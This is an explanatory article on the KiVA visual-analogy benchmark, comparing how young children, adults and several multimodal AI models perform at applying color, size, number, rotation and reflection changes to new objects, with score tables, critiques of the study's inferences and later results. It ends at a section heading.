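# KiVA: Eunice Yiu's comparison of children and multimodal AI models on visual analogies

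## What does KiVA test, and why compare AI models with young children?

KiVA (Kid-inspired Visual Analogies) tests whether AI models can see how an everyday object changes and apply the same change to a different object. In one trial, the top row has two pictures of a toy duck, upright on the left and turned by 90 degrees on the right. Below are three pairs of pictures, each starting with an upright figure of a boy and ending with the boy changed in some way. The solver has to pick the pair in which the boy makes the same turn as the duck.

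Eunice Yiu, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the test with seven co-authors, including the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, also at Berkeley, and Kate Saenko of Boston University. They posted it in July 2024 and presented a larger version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The AI systems they tested are large multimodal models ("models" from here on), which train on text and images and answer questions about pictures. In *KiVA*, Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024) use "visual analogy" to mean a rule that a solver infers from one picture and applies to another. They chose rules that a three-year-old can handle.

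### Relations and looks

"Glove goes with hand, so sock goes with ..." is a simple analogy. The answer is "foot", because a sock is worn on a foot as a glove is worn on a hand. Dedre Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory, one of the works behind KiVA, defines an analogy as carrying relations over from one case to another, regardless of whether the things involved look alike. An atom looks nothing like a solar system, but in the old textbook picture of the atom, both have small bodies circling a large one.

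Young children often match things by appearance instead. *Transformations and transfer* (Goddu, Lombrozo and Gopnik, 2019) reviews decades of such findings. In one study, children asked to find a match for a bicycle preferred a pair of eyeglasses, whose round lenses resemble wheels, to a scooter. In another, three- and four-year-olds saw pictures of animals in some relation, such as bigger and smaller. Without help, they chose the card with a familiar animal over the card with the same relation more than nine times out of ten.

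Goddu and colleagues suspected that preschoolers could do better if the pictures showed somebody making something happen. They tested 168 children aged three and four in four experiments. In the first, an experimenter introduced a wizard called Gwen, who waves her wand and turns an apple into a larger apple, then a dog into a larger dog. Children then chose which of two cards showed what she would do next. The correct card showed a die getting larger, which is the same change applied to a new object. The other showed the apple again, this time squashed flat. A second group saw the same cards with no wizard and had to say which card "goes best" with the earlier ones. Children averaged 3.96 correct answers over six such stories with the wizard and 1.13 without her, while guessing would give three. The three-year-olds averaged 3.33 with the wizard, which is not distinguishable from guessing.

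Children did better in the second experiment, which used animated wizards. Both age groups beat chance, with 73% correct overall. Children did just as well when the right answer was the reverse of what they had seen (two things grow, then a third shrinks), so they seem to have learned that this wizard changes the size of things. The third experiment tested whether children were simply picking whichever object was new. Both answers now showed the same new object undergoing different changes, and children still averaged 4.25 out of six. The fourth experiment kept the animations but removed the wizard, and the score fell to 33%, well below chance.

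The child evidence behind KiVA is strong, but it depends on how the task is presented. Three- and four-year-olds can transfer a relation when an adult presents it as cause and effect, but mostly don't when they are only asked to sort the same pictures. Yiu and colleagues also cite a later paper by Goddu, Yiu and Gopnik (2025) for the claim that young children can draw such analogies.

KiVA keeps the before-and-after pictures and describes them as a transformation. It gives one example of the change and three candidate answers, while the wizard studies gave two of each. All three candidates show the same new object, as in the third wizard experiment, so the duck never reappears as an answer that might attract a solver who goes by looks. KiVA measures whether the solver can tell the right change from other changes. It does little to test the choice between relation and resemblance that children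 in the older studies found difficult.

### What Yiu and colleagues disliked about earlier tests

Researchers already had visual analogy tests for AI. The best known are ARC, François Chollet's set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of colored squares into another; its offshoot ConceptARC; and adaptations of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an old reasoning test for people in which a geometric pattern has a missing piece. Yiu and colleagues first object that all of these use abstract shapes and grids, which are unlike both what people see in daily life and the photographs that models train on. A model might fail these tests just because it is unused to the material. KiVA uses pictures of toys and kitchenware, which makes that explanation much less likely.

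Yiu and colleagues also call the rules arbitrary. Nobody needs to move pixels around a grid by a compound rule in everyday life, and children under six, they say, cannot solve Raven's matrices at all. A model could fail such tests and still have good basic vision. Failure on a task that preschoolers can do is harder to dismiss, which is the main reason the study includes children.

The remaining complaint, which probably shaped KiVA most, is that earlier tests record only whether the final answer is right. When a model gets an ARC puzzle wrong, nobody can tell whether it misread the picture, saw the change but not its exact size, or understood the rule but failed to apply it.

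Many other tests check basic skills, such as whether a model can count objects or name their color. But they only require the solver to describe what is in the picture, not to apply anything from it to a new case.

### The objects and the changes

The pictures come from two existing collections of 3D models, one of scanned household items and one of toys familiar to children. Each trial shows a change in color, size, number, rotation or reflection. Yiu and colleagues picked these five domains because developmental psychologists had already documented them in young children, though not all at the same age. The studies they cite on color and size include work with one-month-olds and newborns, while one they cite on mental rotation concerns children aged three to five.

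KiVA's five domains contain 14 specific kinds of change, with 100 items for each, or 1,400 in all. The same object can undergo different changes in different trials, so recognizing a duck doesn't help predict what happens to it. According to the README file in the project's code repository, *KiVA*, the team took some precautions to avoid ambiguous pictures, using only achiral objects (ones that match their own mirror image) for rotation and reflection, and only flat objects for size changes.

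A harder set, KiVA-adults, has 29 kinds of change and 2,900 items.

| Domain | Changes in KiVA | Further changes in KiVA-adults |
|---|---|---|
| Color | to red, green or blue | to yellow or grey |
| Size | half or double, in height and width together | half or double in height alone, or in width alone |
| Rotation | 90° either way, 180° | 45° or 135° either way |
| Reflection | along the x axis or the y axis | along both axes at once |
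| Number | add 1 or 2, take away 1 or 2 | multiply or divide by 2 or 3 |

One of the additions is a little awkward because flipping a picture along both axes gives the same result as rotating it 180 degrees.

The main difficulty, though, is the change in starting value, not the longer list. According to the project page for *KiVA* (2025), solvers of the basic test have to generalize to a different object, while solvers of KiVA-adults have to generalize to a different object and a different starting value. Suppose three bowls become two bowls. In KiVA the solver then gets three apples, and the answer is two apples. In KiVA-adults the solver gets four apples, and the answer is three. A solver could get the KiVA question right by ignoring the change and choosing the answer with the same final number as the example, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer in KiVA-adults. In a similar rotation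 example in the README, a duck turns 45 degrees, from −135 to −90. A boy starts at −90 and has to end up at −45, so a solver who copies the duck's final position is wrong again.

If two objects become four, the rule could be "add two" or "double". In KiVA, the new object also starts as a pair, so the answer is four under either rule. In KiVA-adults, the new object could start from three. Adding two would then give five and doubling would give six, so a trial that offered both would have two defensible answers. Yiu and colleagues write that they constrained the sampling of number trials in KiVA-adults to distinguish addition from multiplication, and subtraction from division.

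The researchers had to guard against only a small overlap between rules. Under the eight number rules in the table, only three increases fit two rules at once: one object becoming two, one becoming three, and two becoming four. The only ambiguous decreases are the reverse of these three. Leaving out those six examples would remove the problem completely, as would never including the results of both rules among the options.

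There is also code for a third set, KiVA-compositionality, which combines several changes in one trial. Yiu and colleagues intend it for models that have mastered the other two.

### Three questions per trial

Yiu and colleagues split each trial into three steps, each a multiple-choice question, to find out where a solver goes wrong. The idea comes from Robert Sternberg, whose 1977 model treats analogical reasoning as a series of component processes that psychologists can study separately.

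In verbal classification, the solver says what kind of thing changed. For the duck, the right answer is its orientation. The wrong options are drawn at random from the other domains, and "No change" and "Doesn't apply" are always listed. In verbal specification, the solver says how it changed, such as by a quarter turn or a half turn. Visual extrapolation, the duck-and-boy question from the beginning of this section, is the actual analogy. Guessing would score 25% on classification and 33% on the other two, not counting the "Doesn't apply" option. With that option included, guessing would score 20% and 25%.

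The questions do not form a simple ladder. A solver gets the specification question only after a correct classification, since there is little point in asking how far the duck turned if the solver thinks it changed color. The extrapolation question comes in every trial, whatever happened before. Yiu and colleagues wanted to allow for a solver that sees the answer without being able to put the rule into words, and they stress that the verbal questions are a window on the reasoning and no substitute for the visual task. (The repository also has scripts that give GPT-4 the extrapolation question alone.)

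A model that classifies only half of its trials correctly is asked the specification question only on that half, which probably contains the trials it found easier. Its specification score is therefore likely to overstate its ability. Extrapolation scores don't have this problem because they cover all trials.

Developmental psychologists reworded the two verbal questions so that a three-year-old could follow them. The team also tried the new wording on adults and models, but it did not help them, so the team kept the original wording for both.

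### Who took the test

In the 2025 version, 42 children aged three to five did ten trials each, or 420 in total. If spread evenly over the five domains, that is 84 trials per domain, which is enough to show a large gap between children and a model but too few to say much about any one of the 14 kinds of change. The study also included 250 adults. Participants began with a practice trial, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed it three times.

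Four models took part:

- GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images
- o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024 (the paper calls it GPT-o1)
- LLaVA-1.5, an open-source model that can take only one image at a time
- MANTIS, another open-source model, which its makers fine-tuned for conversations with several images

Because of these differences, the models did not all see a trial in the same form. LLaVA-1.5 got all the pictures in a trial stitched into a single image, MANTIS got them separately, and the team tried the OpenAI models both ways. Each model did each of its trials three times, with the answer options in a new order each time, so that a bias toward one letter, such as A, would not be mistaken for understanding. As a side experiment, Yiu and colleagues tried the extrapolation task on a vision model trained without any language, which had to fill in the missing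 corner of a stitched picture.

The 2024 and 2025 versions of the study differ enough that their numbers should not be mixed. The 2024 version tests three models, not including o1, and its main test has 1,400 items. A *KiVA* abstract for a NeurIPS workshop still gives that figure. KiVA-adults was in the appendix of the 2024 version, but the *KiVA* abstract in the ICLR program gives a total of 4,300 items because it counts KiVA-adults along with the main set.

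The earlier version also had different participants. Its 40 adults did 14 trials each for at least $19 an hour plus a cent per correct answer, and its 20 children did ten trials each for stickers. The children were three to seven years old, with a mean age of 4.6, so some were past the preschool age that the later version is about. The same text reports that ten children attempted ten KiVA-adults items each, and none reached a passing score. This is weak support for the claim that young children cannot solve the harder set, although nothing in the wizard experiments suggests that they could.

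## How did children, adults and models score?

Adults got almost everything right, and children scored well above chance on all three questions. The models were good mainly at naming the kind of change. Of the four models, o1 did best on the analogy itself, but it still scored below the three- to five-year-olds when the change involved number or reflection. The two open-source models did no better than guessing.

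These findings cover models from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how current AI performs. In a 2025 contest, a small network trained specially for such puzzles scored 100% on the basic test, according to its developer, jsalvasoler, in *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge* (2025).

The 2025 version of the study presents its scores, including all of o1's, as bar charts. The numbers below come from the 2024 version, which has tables of exact scores for the children, the adults and the three models other than o1. GPT-4V's numbers are for the setup in which it received the pictures separately, as it did in 2025. The 2024 numbers illustrate the pattern that the 2025 version describes, but they are not that version's scores.

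| Question and domain (2024 version, % correct) | Adults | Children | GPT-4V | MANTIS | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: color | 99.2 | 92.7 | 100 | 99.3 | 73.3 |
| Classification: size | 98.8 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 39.7 | 25.3 |
| Classification: number | 95.6 | 90.5 | 74.3 | 86.5 | 50.7 |
| Classification: rotation | 97.5 | 80.5 | 99.6 | 92.2 | 66.7 |
| Classification: reflection | 98.8 | 75.0 | 77.3 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
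| Specification: color | 95.8 | 94.7 | 98.4 | 53.3 | 59.7 |
| Specification: size | 100 | 81.6 | 99.6 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Specification: number | 94.4 | 78.9 | 63.5 | 49.7 | 47.2 |
| Specification: rotation | 95.0 | 75.8 | 65.1 | 51.6 | 47.4 |
| Specification: reflection | 98.7 | 90.0 | 35.9 | 61.6 | 52.1 |
| Extrapolation: color | 99.2 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 36.4 | 29.8 |
| Extrapolation: size | 97.5 | 90.0 | 77.3 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
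| Extrapolation: number | 97.5 | 78.6 | 25.1 | 32.8 | 28.3 |
| Extrapolation: rotation | 92.4 | 63.4 | 28.9 | 37.1 | 33.3 |
| Extrapolation: reflection | 98.7 | 80.0 | 30.3 | 32.0 | 28.3 |

### From naming a change to applying it

The models did best on the classification question. In the 2025 version, o1, GPT-4V and MANTIS all beat the children at classifying rotation and color changes. In the earlier results, GPT-4V recognized a rotation as a change of orientation in 99.6% of trials, compared with 80.5% for the children. LLaVA-1.5 was much weaker and scored at chance on size, which is among the easiest domains for everyone else except MANTIS.

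Scores generally fell when the models had to say how the object had changed, but GPT-4V specified color and size changes almost perfectly and did better than the children on both. It scored lower on the other three domains. Specification scores cover only correctly classified trials, so solvers are easier to compare when each one's specification score is multiplied by its classification score. The product is roughly the share of all trials in which the solver got both answers right. For reflection, it is about 28% for GPT-4V and 68% for the children, and for number it is about 47% and 71%.

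On rotation, though, GPT-4V gave a full description about as often as the children did, at about 65% compared with their 61%. But when it had to pick the picture pair with the same rotation, it scored 28.9% and the children scored 63.4%. MANTIS had a similar problem with color. In 99.3% of trials it correctly said that the color had changed, but it found the matching change in only 36.4%, barely above chance.

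This gap between describing a change and applying it is the study's main result, and it appears in both versions. Yiu and colleagues say that people do not show the same decline. That is clearly true of adults, but the older results for children are mixed. Children's scores fell from 80.5% on classifying rotation to 63.4% on extrapolating it, but rose slightly on color and reflection. Each score rests on only about 40 answers, from twenty children doing two trials per domain, so the margin of error is around 15 points and the drop on rotation may be noise. In the 2025 version, which tested twice as many children, Yiu and colleagues report that the children stayed significantly above chance on both verbal questions and could then apply the change to new objects.

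Some model scores are below the 33% chance level. GPT-4V got 25.1% on number, which is too far below a third to be bad luck. This is probably because of the "Doesn't apply" option, which lowers the score expected from guessing to 25%.

### Domain by domain

The two OpenAI models did best on color and size. GPT-4V matched the children on color analogies and came within 13 points of them on size. When the team combined all the pictures into one image, GPT-4V's extrapolation score fell from 95.9% to 73.5% on color and from 77.3% to 55.3% on size. On number, rotation and reflection, it scored near chance either way.

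In the 2025 version, o1 did better than GPT-4V but was weak in the same domains. It scored below the children on number and reflection. Rotation was also hard for o1, but Yiu and colleagues do not list it among the domains where o1 did worse than children, and the children did somewhat worse on rotation than on anything else. So "models cannot do spatial analogies that children can" is a little too broad as a summary of o1's results. Yiu and colleagues also write in the introduction that the models do not match a three-year-old on number and reflection. But the children in the comparison were just over four on average, and the wizard experiments of Goddu and colleagues suggest that a year makes a difference at that age.

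The team compared children and models only on the trials that children had done, which makes the comparison fair in that respect. It used the full set of trials for the comparison with adults, and three to 13 adults answered each one.

On KiVA-adults, o1 came near the adults only on color. The 2024 tables show a similar split for GPT-4V:

| Extrapolation in KiVA-adults (2024 version, % correct) | Adults | GPT-4V |
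|---|---|---|
| Color | 98.0 | 92.7 |
| Size | 98.3 | 53.7 |
| Number | 97.5 | 26.7 |
| Rotation | 88.8 | 30.0 |
| Reflection | 84.2 | 32.9 |

Adults were not quite perfect on the spatial items in that version, but they were far ahead of the model.

The good color scores are weaker evidence of generalization than they seem. A color rule in KiVA has the form "turns red", so the final color is the same whatever color the new object had at the start, and a solver can still succeed by matching the final color in the example. Color may be the one domain in which KiVA-adults is no more demanding than KiVA. Between the two sets, GPT-4V's score fell by only three points on color but by more than 23 on size. KiVA-adults also has new kinds of size change, such as stretching in one direction, which could account for part of the drop on size.

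None of the ten children who tried KiVA-adults did better than chance, but ten trials each were too few to show that they were guessing. A child would need seven right answers to do clearly better than guessing. Even if every child could get half of the answers right on average, there would be about a 15% chance that none of them reached seven.

### What was hard for people was hard for o1

Yiu and colleagues also checked whether o1 tended to make mistakes on the same kinds of change as people. They calculated o1's average error on the extrapolation question for each of the 14 kinds of change in KiVA, then compared these values with children's average error and adults' response times. Response time was a natural choice for adults because they made so few errors that their accuracy could hardly separate the hard items from the easy ones.

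Children tended to make more errors, and adults to answer more slowly, on the kinds of change that o1 got wrong more often. The paper connects this to psychological research on human vision. The brain processes color and size early in the visual pathway, and infants notice changes in them. Rotation, reflection and number take more deliberate work, such as mentally turning an object or keeping track of several things in sequence.

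Yiu and colleagues call the similar trends in o1 and children intriguing, given how different the two systems are, but say they do not imply that models and children are built alike or function identically.

The correlations call for caution because they rest on 14 data points, which fall into five domains whose members tend to resemble one another. If o1 is good at color and size and bad at the rest, and people also find color and size a bit easier, a positive correlation will appear even if nothing matches within a domain. The children's scores are also noisy. There are about 30 answers for each kind of change, so three more wrong answers would raise an error score by ten percentage points. The match is also imperfect, since rotation was the children's worst domain, while o1 scored below them on reflection and number. The finding that the harder domains for people were broadly the harder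 ones for o1 seems solid, but many different ways of processing a picture could produce it.

### Trials in which nothing changed

In the ordinary trials, "No change" was always a wrong answer. To see whether models would ever use it correctly, the team took a random tenth of the trials for each type of change and made the object on the right the same as the object on the left.

In the trials where nothing changed, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS always reported a change. They were also no better than chance at picking the new object that stayed the same. GPT-4V reliably identified the lack of change only in the size domain. When it did identify it, it gave the same answer at the specification step. Only o1 chose "no change" correctly on both verbal questions across all domains.

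Even o1 then had trouble with extrapolation. It had to find the pair in which the new object stays the same, and it made mistakes when the wrong options showed a reflected object or a different number of objects. These are the two domains in which it scored below the children in the ordinary trials. Perhaps o1 sometimes failed to detect the change in a mirrored object, which would have left it with two options that seemed unchanged.

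The result for the open-source models also affects how to read their classification scores. A model that never picks "No change" is in effect choosing among three options, so it would score 33% by guessing rather than the official 25%. This hardly matters for MANTIS on color or rotation, where it scored above 90% in the older tables, but its 39.7% on size is probably not much better than guessing.

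### Different answers to the same question

Yiu and colleagues used the three runs of each trial to measure how often a model changed its answer. All four models were most consistent on classification and least consistent on extrapolation, especially for number, rotation and reflection.

Consistency helps to distinguish wrong rules from guessing. A model that had settled on a wrong rule, such as always taking a quarter turn for a half turn, could give the same wrong answer three times, while one that picked at random among three options would give the same answer all three times in only one trial out of nine. The rising inconsistency suggests that the low extrapolation scores reflect a good deal of guessing as well as consistent mistakes. Some of the inconsistency also comes from the team running the models at a temperature of 1, which leaves some randomness in their output, so a model with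 a weak preference for one answer would sometimes give another.

### Attempts to get better scores with other prompts

A bad prompt can cause a poor score. In the standard prompt, the researchers already called the model an excellent puzzle solver, told it to think step by step and asked for its reasoning along with the answer. They then tried four other methods.

- **Code.** The model wrote a short Python program that would turn the left picture of the example into the right one. At the extrapolation step it wrote another program for each candidate pair, then said which of these matched the first.
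- **Self-review.** The model reflected on its answer twice for each question.
- **Written instructions.** The model first wrote brief instructions for solving the problem, such as how to tell a 90-degree rotation from a 180-degree one, and then followed them.
- **Worked examples.** The model saw two randomly chosen examples with solutions for each concept before the real trial.

None of these methods raised performance. The failure of the worked examples is probably the most informative, because it makes it less likely that the models simply misunderstood the task. The code method turns a comparison of pictures into a comparison of short programs. But the model still has to identify the change in the pictures before it can write the program, and if it mistakes a reflection for a rotation, the program will contain the same error.

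The team also altered the pictures for LLaVA-1.5, since other researchers had found that vision models can be sensitive to color and size in their input. They replaced the transparent background with a black or white one, and cropped the images around the center to between 90% and 100% of their size. Neither change helped. Because the changes were mild and LLaVA-1.5 was at chance to begin with, these results are weak evidence about whether better pictures would have helped o1.

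## Do the results show that models cannot abstract and generalize?

KiVA does not show that models in general cannot abstract and generalize. It shows that four models from 2023 and 2024 often failed to carry a change over from one object to another, and even the best of them had trouble with number, rotation and reflection. This is a failure to generalize, but either poor vision or poor reasoning could cause it, and the paper's follow-up experiments do not settle which caused the errors on rotation and reflection.

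### From naming a change to abstraction

Yiu and colleagues argue that the test requires "context-dependent abstraction beyond general object recognition", because the same object changes in different ways across trials and the solver has to work out the rule from the pictures at hand. Models often named the kind of change correctly but then chose the wrong picture for the new object. The researchers conclude that part of the failure must lie in extending the change to something new, since the models had already noticed it. On this view, the models cannot reliably map a relation from one object onto another.

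The point about object recognition is sound, but the inference from the gap in scores is weaker, because applying a change takes much sharper vision than naming it. To answer "orientation", a model only has to notice that the duck has tipped over. To pick the right boy, it has to tell a quarter turn from a half turn in the duck and then in three more pairs of pictures. A solver that reasoned perfectly but judged the size of a turn correctly in only 80% of pairs would get all four pairs right in about 41% of trials, and would have to rely on luck or elimination in the rest. Its scores would drop between naming and applying, much as the models' did.

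Yiu and colleagues also checked whether models did better on the analogy after describing the change correctly. o1 did in all five domains, but GPT-4V did only for color and size. The two open-source models, which scored at chance, did no better. On the project page, Yiu and colleagues conclude that extrapolation depends on getting a verbal step right, at least when a model scores above chance. But some pictures are probably clearer than others, and a clear picture is easier both to describe and to match, which could also explain the result.

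### Telling the models the rule

A more direct test is to tell the models about the change. Yiu and colleagues did this in two experiments, using a random tenth of the trials on number, rotation and reflection. In one, they told the models what kind of change had occurred and asked how the object had changed. In the other, they told the models exactly how the object had changed and asked for the matching picture. The models still did poorly on both.

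The samples covered only a tenth of the basic set, or about 40 number items, 30 rotations and 20 reflections. With 20 items, a score near chance has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from the hint.

It is also unclear what the failure means. Once the prompt includes the words "a quarter turn", the model no longer has to infer the rule from the duck. It only has to find the boy who makes a quarter turn, which is matching a description to a picture rather than solving an analogy. If it still picks the wrong boy, it may be misreading the pictures of the boy or failing to connect the words with what a quarter turn looks like. Neither is an inability to abstract a rule. So the experiment shows that the models' trouble goes beyond finding the rule, but the argument that they cannot abstract depends most on their failure to find it.

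### Too many objects in one picture

Yiu and colleagues tested one perceptual explanation, the "binding problem". A vision system that represents color, shape and position separately has to keep track of which color belongs to which shape. People who only glimpse a green square and a red circle sometimes report a red square. With more time, they avoid the mistake by attending to the objects one at a time. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) argues that the binding problem causes many odd failures of multimodal models.

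GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were right every time when asked whether a picture of up to 50 red circles also contained a green one. They were worse at finding a green L among red L's and green T's. Their accuracy on that task was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as more were added. Both kinds of picture were equally crowded, so the number of objects alone can't explain the errors. The models had trouble when the target shared its color with some objects and its shape with others.

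Campbell and colleagues also built a visual analogy task with 200 trials. The model sees a pair of colored shapes, for example two of the same shape in different colors, and chooses which of two other pairs has the same relations. GPT-4V got 91% right when everything was in one image and 99% when each pair was in its own image. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 got 99% or 100% right either way.

This is the best evidence against the broad claim that models cannot abstract. "Same shape, different color" is a relation that holds whatever the shapes and colors are. GPT-4V could match such relations almost perfectly, where guessing would score 50%, although it was near chance on KiVA's number, rotation and reflection analogies. Gemini is an exception. It listed the features of all the objects without error and identified 84% of the relations between pairs, but solved only 56% of the analogies. Separate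 images raised that to 60%, a difference well within the margin of error. Crowded pictures therefore don't explain its problem, which looks more like the one Yiu and colleagues describe.

Yiu and colleagues gave o1 the example and the three candidate pairs as four separate images instead of one composite. o1 did significantly better on color, size and number, but not on rotation or reflection. They conclude that binding alone does not explain its difficulty with rotation and reflection.

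The improvement on number makes sense. If three bowls become two and every candidate starts with three apples, the composite can contain 20 objects, while splitting it leaves roughly five in each image. Campbell and colleagues found that models counted up to about five objects well and got much worse from six. A rotation trial has only two objects per image after the split, so the model has few objects to mix up.

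Campbell and colleagues also argue that, contrary to the usual reading, such errors are a sign of one sort of abstraction. If a model represented "red square" and "green circle" as indivisible units, it could not confuse their parts. The confusion suggests that it represents color and shape separately, which also allows a system to apply what it has learned about red triangles to other red things.

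They inferred this from the models' answers, but later studies have examined models' internal workings. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision language models track objects with a kind of index based on position, regardless of what the object is, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, makes errors in visual search because partly overlapping representations interfere with each other. This work concerns binding, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can tell a quarter turn from a half turn.

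### Seeing a turn or reasoning about it

Even with the binding problem ruled out, poor vision could still explain the models' errors. A model may detect that an object's orientation has changed but not by what angle, as GPT-4V often did in the 2024 results.

KiVA's verbal questions can't settle this because they concern only the example at the top. They test whether a model has read the duck correctly, but not whether it has read the three pairs of boys. Campbell and colleagues asked their models about individual objects and relations as well as the whole analogy, and the same approach would work here. A researcher could ask which way the boy faces in each picture, then look only at the trials in which the model got all of these right. If the model still chose the wrong pair, that would be much stronger evidence of a reasoning failure.

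### Flat pictures and the physical world

Yiu and colleagues attribute the pattern of scores to training data that is mainly flat images and text. In the 2024 version of the paper, they argue that reasoning about number, rotation and reflection is grounded in dealing with the three-dimensional world, and that a model cannot gain that experience by learning which captions go with which pictures.

This is plausible, but no experiment in the paper varied the training data. The paper did not compare the models with one that had experience handling objects, and children differ from all the models in many other ways.

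The changes in KiVA are also two-dimensional. The project's code can apply them to any picture of an object, and the solver never needs to know what the object looks like from behind. The specially trained network that scored 100% on the basic test also learned from pictures, so a system can learn these rules from flat images, at least if it is built for the purpose. Yiu and colleagues could reply that they are explaining how such skills normally develop, and handling toys may well be a very good way to learn what a half turn is, but KiVA doesn't test this.

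The vision model trained without language gives the explanation a little support. Its answer was the candidate picture it rated most probable for the missing corner. It solved some of the analogies and, like the multimodal models, did better on color and size than on number and space.

So simple visual analogies don't require language, and having to answer in words probably isn't what makes the spatial domains hard. The similar profile is consistent with flat images being the problem, but also with color and size just being easier to pick up from pixels.

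### The comparison with children

The child sample was small but large enough for the main contrast. With 84 answers per domain, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 4.4 points if the answers are independent. But each child gave about two answers per domain, and a child who gets one rotation right is more likely to get the other right. In the worst case, each child's two answers are always both right or both wrong, which leaves 42 independent answers and a standard error of 6.2 points. Children would still be far above chance, but close comparisons with o1, such as the one on rotation, are less certain.

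Children and models also got different wording. An experimenter told the children that they were picture detectives who could win coins and stickers, and that the picture on the left "turns into the picture on the right". Models and adults had to say which of three "left-to-right object transformations" was the same as the one on top. The children's version is closer to the wizard stories, in which Goddu and colleagues found that framing mattered a great deal. But the children's wording did not help models or adults when Yiu and colleagues tried it, which is a good reply to the objection that the formal wording held models back. The formal wording might still have hurt the children, but this seems a minor worry if the aim is to find out what children can do.

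The verbal questions themselves may have mattered more. When the team gave 20 children the picture question without the verbal ones, the children did worse. Part of their success seems to have come from being prompted to look for a change and describe it. The models got similar prompts, so this does not make the comparison unfair. But KiVA's main scores measure how well young children do with some guidance, rather than how they would do with the pictures alone.

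### Analogies without pictures

Text puzzles can test analogy without requiring vision. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models on letter strings. For example, if "a b" changes to "a c", what does "g h" change to? Most people say "g i", moving the last letter one step along the alphabet. The test had five puzzles each in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. Everyone saw the order of the letters or symbols first.

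| Letter strings, % correct | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children did about equally well in all three alphabets, while every model got worse. GPT-4o did much better than the children on Latin letters but much worse on symbols. These results are better evidence of a failure to generalize than anything in KiVA, because the rules stayed the same and only the alphabet changed.

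Stevenson and colleagues tried to find out why. All four models could repeat a symbol when the rule called for it, which takes no knowledge of the alphabet. They had more trouble moving one step back or two steps forward in the symbol list. For some models, this may be because they could not work out which symbols came before or after others. But Claude 3.5's analogy scores fell even though it named neighboring symbols about as well in the new alphabets as in the Latin one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT models were also generally good at naming the next or previous letter in made-up alphabets.

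There are two reasons for caution. Stevenson and colleagues limited each reply to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), too few for the models to work through a puzzle in writing. They also mention earlier work in which GPT-4 handled new alphabets by writing and running code, though they point out that children don't do this.

The scoring also counted only the answer that people prefer as correct. Someone who takes the rule to be "replace the last letter with c" will give the defensible answer "g c". Such literal answers made up 13% of GPT-4o's responses, while children and adults gave none. Counting them as correct would raise GPT-4o's overall score from 65% to 78%, compared with 66% for the children, but its scores might still decline from one alphabet to the next.

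Models do much better when the material is familiar. *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (2025) compares eight models with 14,006 Dutch children aged 7 to 12 on analogies between words. The models did as well as the children or better. They relied heavily on association, choosing a word that goes with the last word given, regardless of the relation in the analogy. This did not fully explain their lead.

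The objects in KiVA are ordinary, so unfamiliar material is a poor explanation for the results. The letter-string problems and KiVA probably reveal different weaknesses, so we can't simply combine their results as evidence of a general inability to abstract.

### Imitation and innovation

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) had already compared models with children in a broader argument, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They describe language models and language-and-vision models as cultural technologies, which help people pass on what others already know, and call them "efficient and powerful imitation engines". To see whether the models could also innovate, they tested them on discovering new tools and new causal structures, and compared their responses with children's. In the subtitle, they write that children can do things that these models "Cannot (Yet)". Yiu was blunter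 in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, saying that models "can summarize conventional wisdom" but cannot change or improve on it "in the way a young human can".

KiVA is only loosely connected to this idea, and the paper does not cite the earlier work. Its tasks don't require discovery, because the solver chooses from pictures that are already there and a change such as a quarter turn is familiar. A good imitator that had learned from enough pictures of turned objects should do well, so the imitation argument gives no reason to expect models to fail. A perfect score wouldn't refute the argument either, since applying a familiar change to another toy is very different from inventing a tool.

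## How was the work received, and how do later systems do?

Other researchers have run newer systems on KiVA, with very uneven results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, picked the right picture in 87% of trials, compared with an average of about 81% over the five domains for children in the 2024 version of the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from the same year, got 39%, slightly above guessing. So the original finding no longer holds for every general model, but at least one strong model still showed the same weakness well after o1. There seem to be no published KiVA scores for models from late 2026.

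### From workshop paper to contest

Yiu and colleagues presented KiVA at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on multimodal algorithmic reasoning and then at ICLR in 2025. The test was turned into a contest later that year.

The contest was a guest track at a workshop of ICCV, a computer-vision conference in Hawaii in October 2025. Yiu and her KiVA co-author Shiry Ginosar are among the organizers who signed the workshop's abstract, *The Third Perception Test Challenge* by Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues. According to the KiVA Challenge's *Terms and Conditions*, researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind ran the track and offered up to four prizes of up to $1,000 each. The test phase lasted from July 10 to October 10, and competitors had to submit a two-page description of their model.

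There were three levels, and the easy one was the basic test. At the moderate level, the new object also started out different from the example in one feature, as in KiVA-adults. At the difficult level, it started out different in two, such as size and number.

It is unclear who won the KiVA guest track. *Perception Test 2025*, the organizers' later summary (Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), mentions the track but covers only the main tracks' results. The developer of the second-placed entry congratulates the winners in a blog post without naming them.

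### A small network trained for the task

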